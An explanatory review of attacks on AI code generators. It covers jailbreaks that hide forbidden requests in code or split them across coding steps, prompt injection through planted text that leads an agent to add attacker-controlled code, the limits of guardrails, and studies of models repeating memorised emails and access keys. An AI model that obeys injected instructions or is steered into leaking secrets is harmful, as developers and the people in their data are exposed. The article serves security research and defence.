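# Manipulated prompts against AI code generators: how safeguards fail and user data is exposed

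## How AI code generators work, what restrains them and whose data they touch

An AI code generator is a tool that writes computer code using a large language model, a statistical system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Some code generators finish the line a programmer is typing. Others take a request in plain English and work through a whole project by themselves. Well-known products include Cursor, Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Copilot from the code-hosting platform GitHub. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a 2024 survey in which 76% of respondents used AI tools in their development work or planned to.

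Companies that build AI code generators add restraints, usually called guardrails, to try to make the tools refuse harmful requests and protect private data. People can sometimes get around guardrails with a manipulated prompt, which is text written to steer the model away from what its makers or its user intended. Code generators are worthwhile targets because they often run on systems that hold passwords, unpublished code and customers' records.

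### From context to code

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that software converts into numbers. The model calculates which token is likely to follow the ones it has received, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Torka and Albayrak (2024) of the Technical University of Berlin, who reviewed the security of code generators, stress that predicting likely tokens does not guarantee that the resulting code works or is safe.

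A model's context is everything it receives for a task. Early line-completion tools used little context. GitHub (2023) described a Copilot prompt as the code in the programmer's editor plus comments and code from other open files, and a suggestion as one or more lines of proposed code. The programmer accepted or ignored the suggestion, and the code did not run until someone ran it. Chat versions use more context. According to GitHub, Copilot Chat combines the user's question with material such as open files or data from the repository, which stores a project's files and their history.

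A coding agent is a code generator that can also read files, run commands and use online services by itself. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which studied the source code of eleven such systems, describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the program that connects the model to the world. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two work together in OpenAI's Codex. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

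The commands usually run on the developer's own computer. In the tests for *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Code had full access to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. An agent with such access to a developer's computer can open any private folder or saved access key that the developer can open with a command, unless something outside the model blocks it.

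### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The programmer's request, the vendor's instructions and the contents of a stranger's web page all reach the model as text. Codex attaches a role to each message, and Bolin gives the order of priority as system, developer, user, then assistant. But the role only indicates how much weight the content should have. Unit 42 attributes prompt injection to the model's inability to reliably distinguish instructions from data. In the chat structure Unit 42 describes, a file or web page that the user attaches enters the conversation before the user's typed message and under the same role.

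Two kinds of attack exploit this weakness, and they differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to do what its guardrails forbid. In a harmless example, a company limits its code generator to programming questions. An employee gets a cake recipe from it by asking for a sample program with the recipe in its comments.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. An outsider plants instructions in text that the model will process while working for the user. For example, a stranger could add a line to the manual of a free software package, asking any AI that reads it to end its answer with a joke about penguins. A developer who never saw that line could then ask a coding agent how to install the package and receive the installation steps followed by a penguin joke.

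The literature does not use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" consistently. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) uses "direct prompt injection" for manipulation by the user and "indirect prompt injection" for instructions hidden in retrieved content. Much of what other writers call direct injection is a jailbreak in the sense used here. It is better to reserve "prompt injection" for the indirect kind, because the two need different defences.

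According to *SkillShield* (2026), a successful injection against a coding agent can delete files, widen the attacker's privileges or install a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. In a proof of concept with no real victim, Unit 42 gave an assistant a small collection of social media posts, one of which contained planted instructions, and asked it for code to analyse the posts. The assistant wrote the analysis and added a function that would fetch commands from an attacker's server and run them, which it disguised as a step for fetching more data. A user would still have had to run that code, but a coding agent with shell access might have run it itself.

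Larger tests report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model produced the forbidden result. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot by loading manipulated coding-rule files into them, assigning normal tasks in five real codebases and recording the commands that followed. The attacks succeeded at similar rates in TypeScript and Python projects, and manipulated assistants could map a project's folders to find sensitive files. The researchers conclude that the flaw is in how these assistants process outside text, which would explain why it appears across products and models.

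### What each guardrail can and cannot stop

The innermost guardrail is refusal training, in which developers reward a model for declining harmful requests, often on the basis of human ratings. This stops many plain requests for harmful material, and it carries over to every product built on the model. But it works unevenly. When Unit 42 put a dangerous question to an assistant's chat window, the assistant refused, but the researchers could get an answer through the auto-completion feature. Refusal training also depends on the model recognising harm, and *SkillShield* lists techniques that change how a malicious request is presented without changing its purpose. An injected instruction may not look harmful at all, because it may ask for something a coding agent does routinely, such as reading a settings file or posting a comment.

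The next restraint is standing instructions, which vendors and employers write to define the tool's role and limits. The harness places them in the prompt ahead of the user's request. They are easy to change and work well for routine matters such as coding style. But they are a weak security barrier, because they are just more text in the prompt, and an attacker can write text that imitates or contradicts them. Unit 42 also found some assistants that called their underlying model directly from the user's side, so a user could bypass the product and supply entirely different standing instructions.

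Input and output filters are separate programs that check text going to and from the model. An older guide from GitHub describes a filter that cut off Copilot responses containing email addresses, IP addresses or hard-coded credentials. Such a filter can catch a password in a recognisable format even when the model fails to withhold it. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, its cloud agent removes hidden characters that could conceal instructions in a comment or an issue (a bug report or task posted to a project). This does not stop instructions written in visible text. Encoding can also disguise text from a filter, and a check on displayed answers cannot stop a command from sending data out. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviewed 18 defences from earlier work and found that most stop fewer than half of sophisticated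 attacks that adapt to them.

Permissions limit what the tool can do, regardless of what the model produces. Some require the user's approval before an action. Others are technical barriers, such as a sandbox, which lets a program reach only certain files and networks. These controls vary widely among products. Barbaste and colleagues found that the smallest system they studied had only limits on cost and number of steps, while Codex combined policy rules, a second model that reviews approvals and a sandbox for three operating systems. However, Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools connected from elsewhere must enforce their own guardrails.

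Permission prompts protect users only if users read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Anthropic nevertheless replaced the permission prompts on most individual and team plans with a classifier, a program that judges each proposed action and interrupts only for risky ones. The company reports that the classifier matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. It had also warned, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier may let some risky actions through, for example when the user's intention is ambiguous.

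The safeguards on GitHub's command-line agent depend heavily on settings. The GitHub card states that all actions require explicit permission, but also that users can switch off the permission prompts and typically do so when they let the agent work unattended. GitHub's cloud agent has firmer limits. It can reach only the repository it is working in, it receives only the passwords and keys deliberately assigned to it, and a firewall blocks connections to unapproved addresses by default. GitHub tells outside security researchers that it already knows about injection through issues, comments and files, and that the agent's environment is "the boundary we care about". This is a sensible place to draw the line, but no permission prevents misuse of the access that the agent needs for its work.

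### Three routes to exposed data

The data at risk includes personal data, secrets and private code. EU data protection law defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person. A secret is a password, access key or token that opens an account or system. Even if it reveals nothing about anyone by itself, it may give access to the records of thousands of people. Private code is a company's property and can also contain personal data and secrets.

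One route to exposure starts in training. Code models learn from billions of lines of code collected online, in which programmers have left names, email addresses and working passwords. Models can repeat some of these passages, which is known as memorisation, and a suitable prompt may draw them out. The people whose data is exposed this way may never have used a code generator, and they have little chance of noticing the leak. Torka and Albayrak cite other researchers' percentages for such leaks and warn of attacks that reveal whether a particular piece of data was in the training set. Permissions on a user's computer cannot prevent these leaks because the data is already inside the model.

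Data can also leak from the agent's context. The agent has legitimate access to a file or secret, and an outsider's planted instructions cause it to send the material elsewhere. This harms the developer using the tool, the employer who owns the code and any customers whose records were in the files. Secrets are often within the agent's reach, for example in the configuration files that connect it to outside tools, and an agent that can read such a file can read the keys in it. GitGuardian's *GitHub Copilot security and privacy* reports 24,008 different secrets found in public files of this kind during 2025. GitGuardian sells software that detects such leaks, and these ones occurred because developers published the wrong files, not because anyone manipulated a prompt.

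The third route exposes data that the tool never held. An attacker uses a code generator, often after a jailbreak, to write or run programs that break into someone else's system. The victims are the organisation under attack and the people in its records, such as patients, taxpayers or customers, who have no connection with the tool or its maker. Permission prompts offer no protection because the attacker answers them. The remaining safeguards are refusal training, filters and any monitoring the vendor does on its own servers.

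### Torka and Albayrak's claim and the evidence behind it

In their December 2024 review, Torka and Albayrak connect these concerns, writing that reverse psychology, prompt injection and jailbreaks enable the "undermining of social and ethical constraints as well as data protection mechanisms". They cite only one work for this claim, *From ChatGPT to ThreatGPT* by Gupta, Akiri and colleagues (2023).

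That paper supports the first half of the claim. Gupta and colleagues used role play and other manipulated prompts on ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and obtained code resembling several known types of ransomware and other malicious software. Much of the code was closer to an outline than a working program, and some attempts failed. In a later comparison in the paper, ChatGPT refused similar requests despite role play and jailbreaks. The results show that the guardrails of the time could fail, but give little indication of how often.

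Gupta and colleagues provide little support for the claim about data protection. Their closest example is a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its hidden standing instructions, which were confidential but contained no user's data. The paper also lists real privacy problems, none of which involved a manipulated prompt: ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and partial card numbers in March 2023, Italy's regulator banned the service over its use of personal data, and Samsung employees pasted confidential company information into it. ChatGPT can write code, and Torka and Albayrak count it among the code generators, but the version in these experiments was a chatbot without access to a developer's files. Torka and Albayrak's claim about data protection may well be true, but it needs evidence from tools that hold private data, which this reference does not provide.

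The review also contains a table of risks and remedies:

| Risk | Remedies in Torka and Albayrak's table |
|---|---|
| Untrusted training data | Verified sources, code analysis tools |
| Prompt injection | Input validation, filtering and sanitising |
| Data poisoning (planting faulty or malicious training data) | Data verification, tracking of sources, detection of anomalies |
| Jailbreaks | Regular security updates, strict input and output filters |
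| Outdated software libraries | Regular updates and vulnerability scans |
| Breaches of ethical standards | Ethical guidelines, explainable AI |

Input validation is an old and effective defence in ordinary software, where a program can check that a date field contains a date. Natural language has no such fixed format, so an instruction planted in a bug report can pass as part of the report. Ethical guidelines depend on people following them, and Torka and Albayrak themselves note that employees often disregard company rules on AI. Explainable AI methods, which show why a system produced an output, could help an investigator trace what went wrong but would not by themselves stop an agent from sending a file.

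Torka and Albayrak also recommend access controls, encryption, authentication, filtering proxies and running the model on one's own hardware. These measures are more relevant to coding agents, although the review is mainly about tools that return code for a person to inspect. They exclude privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains more access than intended, from their catalogue of attacks because they consider it mainly a matter of the surrounding infrastructure. For a coding agent, that infrastructure includes the developer's computer and every account it can access.

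## The 2024 tests of GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q

Torka and Albayrak could have cited stronger evidence for their claim about data protection. In August 2024, four months before their review, researchers from Nanjing University, the University of California San Diego and the University of Michigan released a study of two commercial code generators, GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether manipulated prompts could make the two tools write forbidden content and whether such prompts could make Copilot reveal personal data about GitHub users. Their paper appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence as *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools*.

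Both products have changed a lot since 2024, so the results are best read as a record of the versions tested then. The researchers tested the feature that completes code as a programmer types and left out the chat windows. Copilot's completions came from a fine-tuned version of Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with today's coding agent. The paper lists the model behind Amazon Q as unspecified.

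### Forbidden requests inside code

The refusal test used 80 forbidden requests, 20 each for illegal content, hate speech, pornography and a general category of harmful content. GPT-4 wrote them based on OpenAI's usage policy. The researchers embedded each request in a code file so that the tool would answer it while completing the code. They ran the whole set five times, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer violated the policy. The attack success rate was the number of harmful answers divided by the number of requests.

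The most effective method succeeded in 99.4% of 400 attempts on Copilot and 46.3% of attempts on Amazon Q. The researchers also tested their methods on three of OpenAI's general models and compared these methods with two existing attacks: role-play prompts in ordinary language, and CodeAttack, a code-based method from another research group.

| Tool or model | Role play in ordinary language | CodeAttack | Simpler method of Cheng and colleagues | More complex method of Cheng and colleagues |
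|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | – | 40.0% | 99.4% | 41.3% |
| Amazon Q | – | 1.3% | 46.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.3% | 56.3% | 68.3% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4 | 18.8% | 25.0% | 23.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 40.0% | 36.5% | 41.3% |

In their introduction, Cheng and colleagues compare the attack success rates of 99.4% on Copilot and 46.3% on Amazon Q with the 18.8% and 0% that role play achieved on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This comparison changes both the attack and the model, which makes the code generators look worse than they were. The same method succeeded 99.4% of the time on Copilot and 36.5% on GPT-4o. That gap is still large, but Copilot's older model may explain some of it.

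The success rate on Amazon Q depends heavily on the details of the test. The main experiment used Python. When the researchers repeated it in Go, a less common programming language, the rate rose to 71.3% on Amazon Q but hardly changed on Copilot. When they removed one element of the prompt, it dropped to 7.5% on Copilot and 5% on Amazon Q. The rate fell because the tools usually treated the file as ordinary programming and returned ordinary code, not because the guardrails had become stronger.

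GPT-4's role in this experiment was awkward because it wrote the requests, judged the answers and was also one of the models tested. The researchers rely on earlier work that found its judgments agree closely with people's. An answer can also violate the usage policy without being much use to anyone, and none of the four categories deals specifically with malicious software. The 99.4% figure therefore shows that Copilot's refusals were very weak, but not how well Copilot could have helped a criminal write a working attack program.

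In a January 2024 FAQ entry, GitHub stated that Copilot blocked offensive language in prompts and avoided suggestions in sensitive contexts. Half of the test requests concerned hate speech or pornography, which such filters should have caught, but Copilot stopped almost none of them. Amazon Q did better on pornography, often breaking off a completion early.

### Why refusals transfer poorly to code

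Cheng and colleagues give three main reasons for these results. The most important is that developers conduct most safety training in ordinary language, while the model's general training is much broader and includes enormous amounts of code. A model can therefore understand a forbidden request in code without having learned to refuse it in that form. This idea comes from an earlier study, *Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. *Jailbroken* also describes how developers train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and how a prompt can bring these two goals into conflict.

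The results for GPT-4o support this explanation. With the same forbidden requests, role play in ordinary language never succeeded, while the three code-based methods succeeded between 36.5% and 41.3% of the time. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o specifically against well-known role-play prompts, which would exaggerate the difference. The form of the prompt made little difference for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the more complex code-based method did worse than role play on both.

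Later research suggests the same. Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, cite RedCode, a set of tests in which coding agents accepted unsafe operations more readily when they were expressed in code than in ordinary language. They add that coding tools often receive harmful text as material to process rather than as a question to answer. A refusal then looks like a failure to finish the job. The problem is probably worse for completion tools, whose purpose is to continue whatever is in the file.

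The second reason is that Copilot gathers context from several places, including other open files, so a check on the file the programmer is editing can miss a request elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues tested this on Copilot in two ways, which succeeded 72.5% and 52.3% of the time. Both rates are well below 99.4%, so the wide context gave attackers more options but was not Copilot's main weakness.

The researchers also blame time pressure. Programmers expect a completion almost at once, which leaves little time to check it, and the researchers believe the tools therefore relied mainly on lists of sensitive words. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how long better checks would have taken. Amazon Q stopped early on pornography, which suggests that a completion tool could do more than Copilot did.

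### Email addresses and locations of GitHub users

In the second half of the study, which concerned memorisation, Cheng and colleagues tested only Copilot, because GitHub had stated that Copilot's training data included public repositories. They prompted Copilot to produce GitHub usernames and then each user's email address and location. They checked the answers by looking up the users through GitHub's public data service.

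Copilot produced 2,704 usernames, and 2,173 of them (80.4%) belonged to real accounts. Of these users, 712 had a public email address, and Copilot gave the exact address for 54 (7.6%). A location was available for 1,109 users. Copilot's answer matched it exactly in 100 cases (9.0%) and partially in another 214 (19.3%).

In the abstract, Cheng and colleagues add the last two figures together and report "314 physical addresses associated with GitHub usernames". The term "physical addresses" is misleading because it suggests streets and house numbers, and the researchers do not report that Copilot revealed any. The location on a GitHub profile is an optional line of text in which people typically enter a city or country, and the paper's results table lists these entries as locations.

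Partial matches weaken the number further. The researchers counted a partial match whenever Copilot's answer contained the profile entry or the profile entry contained the answer. By that rule, "Germany" matches "Berlin, Germany", so a model with no information about a user could get a match by naming a large country. A fairer summary is that Copilot gave 54 correct email addresses, 100 correct locations, and 214 answers compatible with what the user had written.

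Even some of the exact matches could be lucky guesses. Many people build their email address from their name or username. In the example the researchers print, with some letters hidden, the address largely repeats the username, so a model could have guessed it without having seen it. Usernames are also easy to guess, since GitHub has so many accounts that a plausible short name often belongs to someone. For locations, a model can name a big technology centre or infer a country from the language of a surname.

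The paper reports no control test that would help separate memorised addresses from guesses. The researchers could have asked Copilot about accounts opened after its training ended, or compared its answers with those of a simple rule, such as adding a common email provider to every username. They also could not search Copilot's training data for the 54 addresses, as is possible with models whose training data is open. Copilot had probably memorised some of them, because 54 exact matches is a lot to attribute to chance, but the study does not show how many.

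The harm was also limited because the addresses were already public. Anyone could have used the same service as the researchers and got the right address every time, while Copilot failed to give it for 658 of the 712 users. Leaks would be more troubling among the 1,461 real users who had no public email address. Some of them may once have displayed an address and later removed it, and a model could still output the old one. The test could not detect this because it had no public address to compare with the answers.

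Public information can still cause harm when a model repeats it. People who edit a profile cannot change what a trained model has already learned from the old version. The model may also wrongly connect a person with someone else's email address.

The study supports one part of Torka and Albayrak's claim quite directly, because it shows that a manipulated prompt defeated a data protection mechanism in a code generator. Cheng and colleagues found that such a prompt could easily get around Copilot's filter for email addresses, although the information that the researchers could confirm was already public. GitHub has also described an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching public code, but it applies only to suggestions of more than about 150 characters, and email addresses are much shorter.

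### GitHub's position and its new training terms

The paper's ethics statement does not mention any contact with GitHub or Amazon before publication, and neither company appears to have responded publicly to the study. GitHub did respond to a similar finding by the security company Apex, whose researchers had got Copilot to produce malicious output by placing chat exchanges inside code. According to the security news site Dark Reading, GitHub called the results "off-topic chat responses" and disagreed that they were a vulnerability, but said it was continuing to improve its measures against harmful and offensive output.

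The current rules of GitHub's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, reflect the same position. GitHub does not pay for reports of Copilot chats unrelated to programming, or of suggested strings that merely look like access tokens. It refers reports about inline suggestions in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code to Microsoft, which owns and maintains that feature. Most findings from the refusal test would probably not qualify for payment under these rules.

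This policy is partly reasonable, because a user who gets Copilot to write something offensive has not broken into anyone's account, and a string that looks like a token is often meaningless. But the policy gives researchers little reason to report weak refusals, and it could discourage them from reporting a real password that Copilot had memorised. If the password works, it gives access to someone's account even if the person who found it can't prove where it came from.

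GitHub has since changed what it may use for training. Its documentation still says the models behind inline suggestions were trained on publicly available text and code. But GitHub's March 2026 *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* also allow training on prompts, suggestions and code snippets from people's use of Copilot. Individual users can opt out, and the change does not apply to accounts provided by an organisation. GitHub says that it does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, and that it removes identifying details or combines data "when possible".

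This weakens the reassurance that Copilot can only repeat what was already public. GitHub acknowledges that the snippets may come from private repositories. Unless an individual user has opted out, unpublished code could therefore enter the training data through a Copilot session, even though GitHub never trains on the repository itself. A future model would not necessarily repeat that code, since models memorise only a small part of what they process. But a new version of the 2024 data test would have to consider private code as well as public profiles.

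### Newer tests of refusals

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a code generator would write forbidden text of any kind. In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) tested whether models refuse to write malicious software specifically. Their test collection, from July 2025, covers 13 types, including ransomware, spyware and programs that record what a person types. It contains direct requests, disguised requests and conversations that divide a harmful task into as many as five steps, some of which look harmless. Another language model wrote the prompts, and the researchers checked by hand that everything in the two test sets of 200 prompts was malicious in intent.

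The rejection rate is the share of prompts that a model refused, so higher is better. The scoring was strict, and even partial help counted as a failure. No model did well. Among the commercial models, the average rate ranged from 13.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 54.5% for Amazon Nova Pro, with GPT-4o at 33.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 48.8%. Models that anyone can download ranged from 2.5% to 49.0%.

Most models refused direct requests fairly reliably but did worse on disguised requests and multi-step conversations. Compared with single jailbreak prompts, the conversations lowered GPT-4o's rejection rate by 45 percentage points and that of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the best of the downloadable models, by 54. Each step can be a normal programming task, so a model has to evaluate the steps together to detect a harmful request.

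Zhou and colleagues also show that results depend heavily on the choice of test. The smallest Qwen model refused all the coding requests from AdvBench, an older and widely used collection, but only 8.3% of those in MoCHA. Further training on MoCHA's examples raised rejection rates considerably with little loss of coding ability.

MoCHA's prompts are all in English, and the researchers did not run the resulting code, so some of the attacks counted as successful may have produced programs that do not work. They wrote the conversations in advance, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the model's answers. The models tested date from 2024 and have since been replaced.

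*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes a smaller experiment from March 2026 that used newer models and an attacker that could adapt. A specially trained language model tried to jailbreak Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. It pursued five harmful goals with each model, for 15 conversations in total, each up to ten rounds long. Three models scored every answer from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete, usable help). A conversation counted as a jailbreak if the median score reached 4.

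Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three in the first round and one in the second. Models that resisted at the beginning tended to refuse more firmly as the conversation went on, and there was no sign that persistence gradually weakened their refusals. One of the six attempts to get malicious code succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program for flooding a server with traffic after the attacker presented it as a way to test a network. None of the three attempts to violate someone's privacy succeeded.

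Owiredu-Ashley emphasises that these numbers are too small to rank the models. Each model had only one conversation per goal, and a second might have gone differently. The attacking model was also trained only on single prompts, and in earlier trials with longer conversations it drifted from its goal and began to exchange pleasantries with its target. A more capable attacker might eventually have succeeded.

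MoCHA and ADVERSA seem to disagree about long conversations because they tested different things. The attacker in ADVERSA kept returning to one harmful goal, so each attempt gave the model another chance to recognise it. In MoCHA, the goal was split into pieces across the conversation, and a model could help with several of them before the purpose became clear. MoCHA's approach is also closer to how people use a coding agent, which usually handles a large task as a series of small ones.

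Kumar and Maple tested Copilot itself between April and June 2026, with four Claude and Gemini models. They recorded 8 unsafe answers out of 816 when they made harmful requests directly in chat, and 8 again when they presented each request as a single code-repair task. When they spread the same requests over a multi-step coding job, all 816 answers were unsafe. This suggests that developers have largely closed the simple gap between language and code that Cheng and colleagues found in 2024, at least for these four models. The remaining weakness is in longer jobs, where checking each message separately can pass every step and still miss the harmful result.

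## Personal data and passwords that code models repeat from training

Cheng and colleagues could not tell how many of Copilot's 54 correct email addresses were memorized from training data and how many were correct by chance. Two earlier studies had the same problem. Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023), in *CodexLeaks*, looked for many kinds of personal data in answers from Codex, the OpenAI model that then powered Copilot. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, looked for access keys in answers from Copilot, Amazon's CodeWhisperer (the predecessor of Amazon Q) and four other tools.

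### Why models memorise

In training, a model predicts each next token of a passage, and the training software adjusts the model to make the correct token more likely. The procedure treats a password like any other text. A model can learn the grammar of a programming language from millions of different examples, but it can get better at predicting the random characters of a key only by memorizing them. If the same key appears in several files, each copy pushes the model further toward memorizing it.

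*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists four factors that studies have found to increase memorisation: rare or unique sequences, duplicates, larger models and longer prompts. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (Catal, Rani and Gall, 2025) found that code models mostly memorise frequent and predictable snippets. These findings are compatible. A standard licence text is easy to memorise because it is so common, and repeating it harms nobody's privacy. A key is harder to memorise, but it is unique and programmers often copy it from file to file, both of which make memorisation more likely.

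Even if a model memorises only a small part of its training data, that can be a lot of text. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the language model GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

### Telling a memorised secret from an invented one

Models also invent secrets. A code generator trained on thousands of keys can write one that has the right opening letters and length but that no company ever issued. Researchers who train a model themselves can get a clear answer about whether it repeats secrets by planting made-up ones, called canaries, in the training data and checking for them in the output. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) warns that such tests are good for comparing training methods but do not measure the risk to real records.

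Outsiders testing a commercial tool cannot plant anything. One option is to measure how predictable the model found its own answer, using a quantity called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i. The perplexity is 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 1,000 if every token had a probability of one in a thousand. Memorised text tends to have low perplexity, but so does ordinary code. Niu and colleagues tried a perplexity filter on CodeParrot, a model with public training data. The filter kept 89% of the genuine repeats but also about 80% of everything else. Just 16% of what it kept was genuine, so it was useful only as a first step.

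Both teams therefore searched GitHub for the models' answers. A match is stronger evidence of memorization for some kinds of data than for others. A test key from the payment company Stripe contains 24 random characters from an alphabet of 62, which allows about 10⁴³ combinations. If a model produces an existing key, that key was almost certainly in its training data. A matching birth date is much weaker evidence, because a century has only about 36,500 possible dates and a model can easily produce a real one by chance.

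A search also misses whatever people have since removed, as in Cheng and colleagues' test. If a programmer deleted a key after the model's training, the model will seem to have made it up, so the published counts are probably too low.

### CodexLeaks and the 28.2% figure

Niu and colleagues wrote 512 prompts covering 19 types of information and collected five answers to each from Codex, using OpenAI's direct interface rather than Copilot. A perplexity filter reduced the 2,560 answers to 1,443, and a GitHub search narrowed these to the 124 that appeared there between 1 and 100 times. Two of the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 43 leaks.

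The study found leaks in 28.2‰ (2.82%) of the model's answers in the identifiable information category, 7.8‰ (0.78%) in private information and 6.4‰ (0.64%) in secrets. The symbol ‰ means parts per thousand, but people often quote these figures as percentages, which makes them ten times too high.

| Kind of information | Answers | Confirmed leaks | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable (such as addresses, phone numbers, birth dates) | 1,170 | 33 | 2.82% |
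| Private (such as medical and bank records) | 765 | 6 | 0.78% |
| Secret (such as passwords and private keys) | 625 | 4 | 0.64% |
| All | 2,560 | 43 | 1.68% |

The abstract also gives a rate of about 8% of prompts (43 divided by 512), which is correct only if no prompt produced more than one leak. All these rates come from prompts designed to draw out personal data, so they do not show how often an ordinary programmer would encounter such data.

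In 30 of the 43 cases, the information belonged to someone other than the person in the prompt. Niu and colleagues found that Codex often gave details of other people from the same file. This makes the method unreliable for an attacker seeking one person's data, but it exposes people the prompt didn't mention. Fifteen of the leaks were birth dates, and 14 of those belonged to someone else. Some of these dates may well be coincidences, although the researchers checked where each one appeared on GitHub.

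The researchers reported their findings to GitHub and OpenAI. GitHub pointed to its procedure for removing content from its platform but did not respond specifically to the leak from the model.

GitGuardian found at least one exposed secret in 6.4% of a sample of about 20,000 repositories where Copilot was active (more than 1,200 repositories), compared with 4.6% of all public repositories. This figure is unrelated to CodexLeaks and does not measure memorisation. A programmer may have typed the secret, and teams that use Copilot may differ from other teams in many ways. GitGuardian later counted nearly 29 million exposed secrets in 2025, a rise of 34%, and about twice as many leaks in code changes made with AI as in those made by people alone. That count, summarised in OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), does not measure memorisation either. Such leaks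 matter here mainly because future models may train on them.

### Access keys from Copilot and five other tools

Huang and colleagues collected 900 public files from GitHub, 50 for each of 18 types of secret. They removed the secrets and had each tool fill in the gaps. For the two chatbots, they added instructions meant to bypass their safety training. Four filters then discarded answers that had the wrong format, were not random enough, followed an obvious pattern or contained ordinary words. The researchers called the remaining answers plausible and searched for them on GitHub.

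| Tool | Plausible secrets | Found on GitHub | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,702 | 200 | 7.4% |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer | 129 | 18 | 14.0% |
| Code Llama | 100 | 24 | 24.0% |
| Stable Code | 52 | 11 | 21.2% |
| Gemini | 444 | 8 | 1.8% |
| ChatGPT | 94 | 4 | 4.3% |

Copilot's totals are high partly because it offered up to ten suggestions per prompt, while CodeWhisperer offered one. The researchers collected 2,702 strings from Copilot that looked like credentials, but Copilot probably made up most of them. GitGuardian overstated the result by calling all 2,702 "hard-coded credentials".

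Of the 200 confirmed secrets that Copilot produced, 103 were ones the researchers had just removed from the file. These prove memorisation, but an attacker with the original file would already have the key. The other 97 are more worrying because they came from elsewhere on GitHub, so a prompt built from one project exposed another project's key.

For ethical reasons, the researchers tried only three types of key, all meant for testing payments without real money. Two keys worked, and both were examples from Stripe's documentation, which explains why several tools reproduced them. The study therefore shows that commercial code generators memorised secrets, but not that anyone could have used one to enter a real account. Some of the untested keys may have worked.

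The prompts needed realistic code around the gap to draw out many secrets. When the researchers wrote short prompts by hand, Copilot produced only eight secrets that they could find on GitHub, and four of the six tools produced none. A programmer is therefore unlikely to come across someone else's key by accident.

### Evidence from 2026

*Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether the risk has fallen. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS and two DeepSeek models with a new method that hides the request for personal data inside a routine programming task, and also repeated the CodexLeaks method. The table gives confirmed leaks as a share of answers or, for the new method, of requests.

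| Kind of information | CodexLeaks, 2023 | CodexLeaks method, 2026 | New method, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | 2.8% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Private | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Secret | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| All | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.8% (GPT), 1.3% (DeepSeek) |

With the older method, the overall rate fell by almost half, but the rate for secrets hardly changed, based on small counts of four leaked secrets in 2023 and seven in 2026. The overall fall may be real, but this comparison cannot establish it, because Ge and colleagues do not say which models they used for the repeat, and GitHub's contents changed in the meantime, which affects what a search can confirm. Some of their totals also differ slightly between tables.

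Refusals explain part of the lower rates. The GPT models refused 39% of the requests made with the new method, and the DeepSeek models refused 31%. Among the requests they accepted, the leak rates were higher, at about 2.9% for GPT and 1.9% for DeepSeek. Without the step that made the request look routine, refusals doubled from 35% to 70%. Refusals make the data harder to reach but leave it in the model, so a better-disguised prompt may still extract it.

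None of these five models is among the strongest of late 2026. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extracted a handful of keys from three models, including GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found matches for them in public code on GitHub. They did not measure a leak rate for these models or check whether the keys worked. Newer models therefore still repeat some memorised secrets, but nobody has shown how common this is.

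### Cleaning the data, filtering answers and unlearning

Anyone who has published a key can cancel it, which makes the memorised copy useless. GitGuardian points out that deleting the key from a project is not enough, because a model may still produce it. Personal data such as a birth date or medical history can't be cancelled, so the companies that build the models have to protect it.

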